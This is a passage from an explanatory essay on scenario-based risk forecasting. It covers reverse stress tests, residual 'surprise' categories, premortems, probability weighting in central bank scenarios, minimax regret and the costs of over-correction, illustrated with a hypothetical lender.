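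The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, ran a reverse stress test on geopolitical risk in 2026 and announced the results on 31 July (ECB, 2026). *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (ECB, 2026) reports that 110 banks each devised a scenario that would cut their common equity by at least 3 percentage points of risk-weighted assets. They traced how the events would cause the losses, estimated the effect on their cash, and listed how they would respond. They couldn't assume any new government support.

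The banks' scenarios varied widely and included wars, sanctions, political instability and interrupted energy supplies. About a quarter mentioned a conflict in the Middle East, and 86 of the 110 listed cyberattacks among the operational problems they might face. A supervisor who gave every bank the same scenario would have learned much less about what each considered its weak points.

Some banks needed extraordinarily severe shocks to reach the target. The ECB points out that such a bank may be very safe, or its models may respond too little to bad conditions. The hypothetical lender is an example of the second case. Its staff fitted their model to mild years, and in that model house prices would have to fall by about 67% to wipe out its capital. A board would probably dismiss a 67% fall as absurd, although a fall of about 30% would actually be enough.

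Several banks also projected little strain on their cash despite the large loss of capital. The median bank's liquidity coverage ratio, which compares its liquid assets with the cash it might have to pay out over 30 days of stress, fell only from 186% to 163%, still well above the 100% minimum. In past crises, doubts about a bank's solvency have often coincided with withdrawals of its funding, so some of these banks probably left out part of the crisis.

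The planned responses had a similar problem. About 40% of the banks said they would sell portfolios or other assets, which is reasonable for one bank but harder when more than 40 try to sell at once.

The exercise also did not require scenarios in which a bank failed. The ECB set the target loss at 3 percentage points of a bank's capital ratio, slightly above the typical fall of about 2.25 to 2.5 points in past European banking crises. A bank that started with equity of 14% of its risk-weighted assets would still have had 11%. About a fifth of the banks chose a higher target, but for the rest, the ECB's target limited how severe the scenario had to be.

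A reverse stress test that starts from real failure removes that limit. It also makes it harder for managers to protect their bonuses by choosing a mild test, as the banker at the Bank of England's seminar described. But managers still judge how likely the failure is, and one who doesn't want to raise more capital can describe a disaster in detail and then call it too unlikely to matter.

### Reserving weight for surprises

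When nobody can name the missing catastrophe, a forecaster can add a residual category. The fault-tree experiments showed that people tend to give such a category too little weight, so it makes sense to base its initial probability on how often past outcomes fell outside every scenario in the set.

As a rough example, if the 2007–09 crisis and the pandemic were the only two surprises in 20 years that fell far from all the Federal Reserve's scenarios, the simple rate is 10% a year. Laplace's rule, which adds one to the number of surprises and two to the number of years, gives 3/22, or about 14%. But two events are so little evidence that, if the years were independent, any true rate from about 1% to 32% would be statistically compatible with the record.

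A longer list of disasters allows a different estimate, which the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking. If the list contains N events, and n₁ of their causes appear exactly once, then

chance that the next event has a new cause ≈ n₁ / N

Suppose a supervisor has a list of 30 severe losses at lenders, and six of the causes appear only once. The chance that the next severe loss will have a new cause is about 6/30, or 20%. If a lender has a 10% chance of a severe loss over two years, the residual category should get a weight of about 2%. The weight depends on how finely the supervisor divides the causes, because "fraud" might appear many times on the list but "fraud by a trader in Singapore" only once.

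Choosing a loss for the category is even harder, because nobody knows what it contains. The table gives it a weight of 5% and scales down the weights of the lender's four original scenarios so that the total is still 100%.

| Assumed loss in the residual category | Total expected loss |
|---|---|
| $37m, the average of the four scenarios | $37m |
| $200m, the worst of the four | $45m |
| $293m, enough to bankrupt the lender | $50m |
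| $800m, a collapse of the whole market | $75m |

The total doubles between the first row and the last, although the weight is the same. Past surprises can help the lender estimate the loss, but the next one may be much larger. The lender may do better to estimate what share of surprises would bankrupt it. If one in three would, the category adds about 1.7 percentage points to the chance of insolvency, and the board at least learns that the chance isn't zero.

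The backstop in the first version of Scenario Synthesis is a similar device. Adrian and colleagues write that a backstop always improves the match with the reference distribution, but is hard to communicate because it has no clear economic meaning. They often prefer to identify the missing risk and write a scenario for it. A specific scenario is also more useful for prevention, since a bank can hold extra cash against "anything else" but can't do much to prevent it.

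### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, a technique that the psychologist Gary Klein made popular, the leader tells a team to imagine that its plan has already failed badly. Each person first spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure, so that the most senior person's view doesn't shape everyone else's. The team then collects the reasons and changes the plan to deal with the most important ones. The exercise makes criticism part of the job, which helps people who have doubts but don't want to seem disloyal.

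Controlled studies support some of the claims for premortems. In *Back to the Future*, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) asked people to explain events that were either certain or possible, and set in either the past or the future. People gave more reasons when the event was certain, regardless of when it was set. The study didn't test whether the reasons were correct, although popular accounts often say that the technique makes people 30% better at identifying the correct ones.

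In a 2010 experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, students judged a plan for handling a flu epidemic at a university. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it in other ways. Lower confidence is useful if the students were overconfident, but it doesn't show that they found the plan's real flaws. To test properly whether premortems find real flaws, researchers would need many plans, including enough that failed, to compare the reasons people gave for failure with what went wrong.

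Cross-impact balance is a more systematic approach. Experts list the factors, give each a few possible states, and score how strongly each state promotes or hinders the states of other factors. The analyst then adds up the scores for each factor's states and looks for combinations in which every factor is in its highest-scoring state.

For the lender, suppose confident investors add 2 points to "funding stays open" and falling house prices add 1 point to "funding freezes". So funding stays open, 2 to 1. But the staff may not know how strongly house prices affect funding. If the true score for falling house prices is 3, funding freezes.

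Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, proposes running such a model many times with scores drawn from an uncertain range. Outcomes that are rare with the experts' best scores may then appear more often. This could reveal a catastrophe caused by an unexpected interaction, but only between factors already listed. The share of runs that end in a freeze isn't the probability of a freeze, because it depends on the ranges the analyst chose. Ross's example, an energy transition, uses data from AI-simulated expert panels, so it shows how the method works but not whether it can anticipate real surprises.

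### Adding a named catastrophe

The most direct remedy is to add the catastrophe to the set as a scenario, which sometimes doesn't require a new model. *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026), a speech by a member of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, discusses the Bank's failure to predict the 2022 peak in UK inflation. Much of the error came from energy prices and other global factors. If the Bank had put the values those factors later took into its models, it would have predicted much of the rise. It could therefore have shown much of the danger with a scenario in which energy prices soared, but it would still have had to decide how likely that scenario was.

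Suppose the lender's staff add a scenario in which a funding freeze costs the lender $400 million. The lender could arrange a standby credit line that costs $6 million over the two years and would reduce the loss in a freeze to $100 million. The line therefore saves $300 million, but only if there is a freeze.

| Weight on the freeze | Expected loss without the line | Average saving from the line | Worth $6m? |
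|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $37.4m | $0.3m | No |
| 1% | $40.6m | $3m | No |
| 4.8% | $54.4m | $14.4m | Yes |
| 10% | $73.3m | $30m | Yes |

The line pays for itself on average if the chance of a freeze is above 2%, so the board only has to agree on whether the chance is above that level, not on an exact weight. The board might buy the line even at a lower probability, because the average saving doesn't include the value of staying in business.

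The 4.8% row shows how easily the format can change the decision. Suppose the evidence supports a weight of 1%, but the person setting it is biased towards equal shares. With five scenarios and a bias as strong as in the earlier example, the weight becomes 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1%, or 4.8%. The lender would then buy a credit line that average savings alone wouldn't justify at the 1% weight.

### Which remedy fits which failure?

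The four kinds of failure need different remedies.

| Failure | What helps | What is still difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Absent case | Reverse stress tests and premortems, or a residual category if nobody can name the cause | Estimating its weight and loss |
| Too-mild worst case | A reverse stress test that starts from real failure, or a more severe named scenario | Deciding where to stop |
| Underweighted case | Comparison with past frequencies or a reference distribution | Rare events leave little evidence |
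| Understated loss | A better loss model, with a reverse stress test as a warning | Testing the model on conditions nobody has seen |

A reverse stress test is the most broadly useful of the four remedies. It can reveal a missing driver, show that the worst case is too mild, and sometimes expose a faulty loss model. But it provides no evidence about how much weight a scenario should get. Forecasters need outside evidence and a comparison like Scenario Synthesis to set that weight. Methods that draw extra scenarios from the tail can make a worst case more severe, but only through drivers already in the model.

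### Should scenarios carry probabilities at all?

Some forecasters avoid choosing weights by not using any. The oil company Shell made this approach famous in the early 1970s, when a planning team under Pierre Wack wrote scenarios that included a sharp rise in oil prices. The planners gave the scenarios no probabilities because managers might have prepared only for the most likely one. Oil prices then rose steeply in 1973. People remember this case because the scenario came true, so it doesn't show how companies that planned the same way did on average.

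Central banks have recently moved in the same direction. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024. As Adrian and colleagues describe it, he found the Bank's fan charts hard to interpret and recommended relying more on narrative scenarios. In April 2025, the Bank of Canada replaced its usual forecast with two scenarios for US trade policy and gave neither a probability. It thought any single baseline would look more precise than the facts allowed. The Central Bank of Armenia has replaced its single baseline altogether.

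The Bank of England's three energy-shock scenarios of April 2026 also replaced a base case. The Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) shows inflation peaking a little above 3.5% in the first two. In Scenario C, energy prices stay high and push up wages and other prices. Khaleej Times' *Bank of England holds rates, warns of inflation threat from Iran war* reports that inflation peaks at 6.2% in Scenario C, and that the Bank thought this scenario would probably call for a "forceful tightening" of policy.

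A scenario set without probabilities can still omit extreme outcomes. Even Scenario C was much milder than the 11.1% inflation the UK had reached less than four years earlier, in October 2022.

The main argument for weights is that people can't decide whether to act on a scenario without some idea of how likely it is. Adrian and colleagues observe that policymakers who see a bad scenario naturally ask whether it warrants a response or a contingency plan. The Bank of England's committee faced this problem in April. The Bank showed how interest rates might respond in each scenario, but noted that these calculations assumed everyone knew which scenario would happen. Nobody knew this when the committee voted 8–1 to keep rates at 3.75%.

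A vote like this implies a rough limit on the probability of Scenario C. Suppose failing to raise rates when Scenario C happens would do four times as much harm as raising them when it doesn't. Raising rates is then the better choice if the probability of Scenario C is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. A member who accepts that ratio and votes to hold is acting as if the probability is lower. The real decision is less stark, because the committee can wait for more information and raise rates later, at the risk of acting too late.

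Published weights would help outsiders tell whether members split in such a vote because they disagreed about the probability of Scenario C or about how bad the consequences would be. Two members could agree on the probability and still vote differently because one worries more about inflation and the other about unemployment.

Taylor argues that scenarios can't provide a baseline probability distribution or replace a coherent view of where the economy is most likely to go. He defends the fan chart because it at least showed that forecasts are uncertain, but he accepts that the Bank had no tool to go with it for discussing tail events. The Bank could use scenarios for that alongside a fan chart.

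Even with good weights, a central bank can't set policy by working out the best interest rate for each scenario and taking the weighted average. Adrian and colleagues cite research showing that this fails because policy affects people's beliefs and the outcomes themselves. For example, cutting rates in response to a risk of recession may make the recession less likely.

The argument for omitting probabilities is strongest when a scenario set is meant to help people notice dangers and prepare for them. When people have to choose between costly actions, they need at least a range of probabilities or a threshold like the lender's 2%. The threshold is often easier to defend because it comes from costs and benefits that people can estimate without knowing how likely the disaster is.

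### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Sometimes people can't agree even on a range. Researchers call this deep uncertainty, which Adrian and colleagues define as disagreement about the right model, the relevant outcomes or the probabilities. People can then use one of several decision methods to find an option that does acceptably well in every scenario, rather than the best option on average.

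One of these methods is minimax regret. An option's regret in a scenario is how much worse it does than the best option for that scenario. The decision-maker finds each option's largest regret and chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose the lender can change nothing, buy the credit line, or halve its lending, which would cost it $30 million in profit and halve every loss. The table shows the total cost of each option in three scenarios.

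| Option | Base case | Housing slump | Funding freeze | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | $20m | $200m | $400m | $294m |
| Buy the credit line | $26m | $206m | $106m | $76m |
| Halve lending | $40m | $130m | $230m | $124m |

The credit line has the smallest maximum regret, so it ranks first under this method, which uses no probabilities. A simpler rule would accept any option that keeps the cost below the lender's $250 million of capital in every scenario. The credit line and halving lending both stay below that limit, but changing nothing does not.

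These methods depend heavily on which scenarios are in the table. Suppose someone adds a market collapse that would cost the lender $800 million and in which the credit line doesn't work. In that scenario, halving lending would cost $430 million and the credit line would cost $806 million. The credit line's largest regret rises to $376 million, so halving lending becomes the preferred option. The result is the same whether the collapse has a probability of 10% or one in a billion, so someone still has to judge which scenarios are likely enough to include.

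Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making, which reduces dependence on a short list of scenarios. Analysts test a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then revise the plan to handle those conditions and test it again. The lender might find that the credit line fails only if several large banks are in trouble at once. Its board could then discuss how likely that is, instead of assigning probabilities to every future. As with other simulations, analysts can test only the drivers they have included.

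### The costs of over-correction

A forecaster who worries about missing the next catastrophe will also predict some that never come. Suppose a crisis has a 4% chance of starting each year, and a warning system detects 80% of crises but also raises an alarm in 10% of ordinary years. Over a century, the system would give about three correct warnings and ten false ones. It could still be worthwhile if warnings led to cheap precautions, but managers who have seen several false alarms may ignore a later correct warning.

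The US government's response to swine flu in 1976 shows that acting on a false alarm can cause harm. After an outbreak at an army base, officials told President Gerald Ford that there was a strong possibility of a widespread epidemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people but stopped the programme that December after some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The epidemic never came. The decision to vaccinate may still have been reasonable on the evidence at the time. But "strong possibility" could mean 5% or 50%, and a number would have made it easier to discuss whether to vaccinate people immediately or make the vaccine and wait.

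Exercises that help people imagine disasters can also make those disasters seem too likely. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reports that experts who worked through detailed scenarios gave the possible outcomes probabilities that added up to well over 100%. Each scenario became more believable, but the experts didn't lower the probabilities of the others enough to compensate. Having a separate group set the probabilities, as *Dark Speculation* proposes, might help. Forecasters should also check that the weights sum to 100%, although a correct total doesn't show that the individual weights are right.

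Very small probabilities cause a different problem when the loss is enormous. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth has an expected toll of eight deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance has an expected toll of 8,000. Nobody can reliably tell these probabilities apart for an event that has never happened, so someone who wants a particular answer can choose the probability that produces it. The calculation can also favour whichever disaster someone has described most dramatically, while equally unlikely disasters get no attention.

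If a decision depends on whether the chance is one in a million or one in a billion, the calculation provides little guidance. A better approach may be to look for precautions that are worthwhile for more ordinary reasons, such as extra cash that would help a bank in a funding freeze or a cyberattack.

Protection can cost more than the losses it prevents. To survive the $800 million market collapse, the lender would need another $550 million of capital. If capital costs it 5 percentage points a year more than borrowing, the extra capital would cost $55 million over two years, more than the $37 million the lender expected to lose across its original four scenarios. It would have to charge borrowers more or lend less, and some families who could have repaid a mortgage wouldn't get one.
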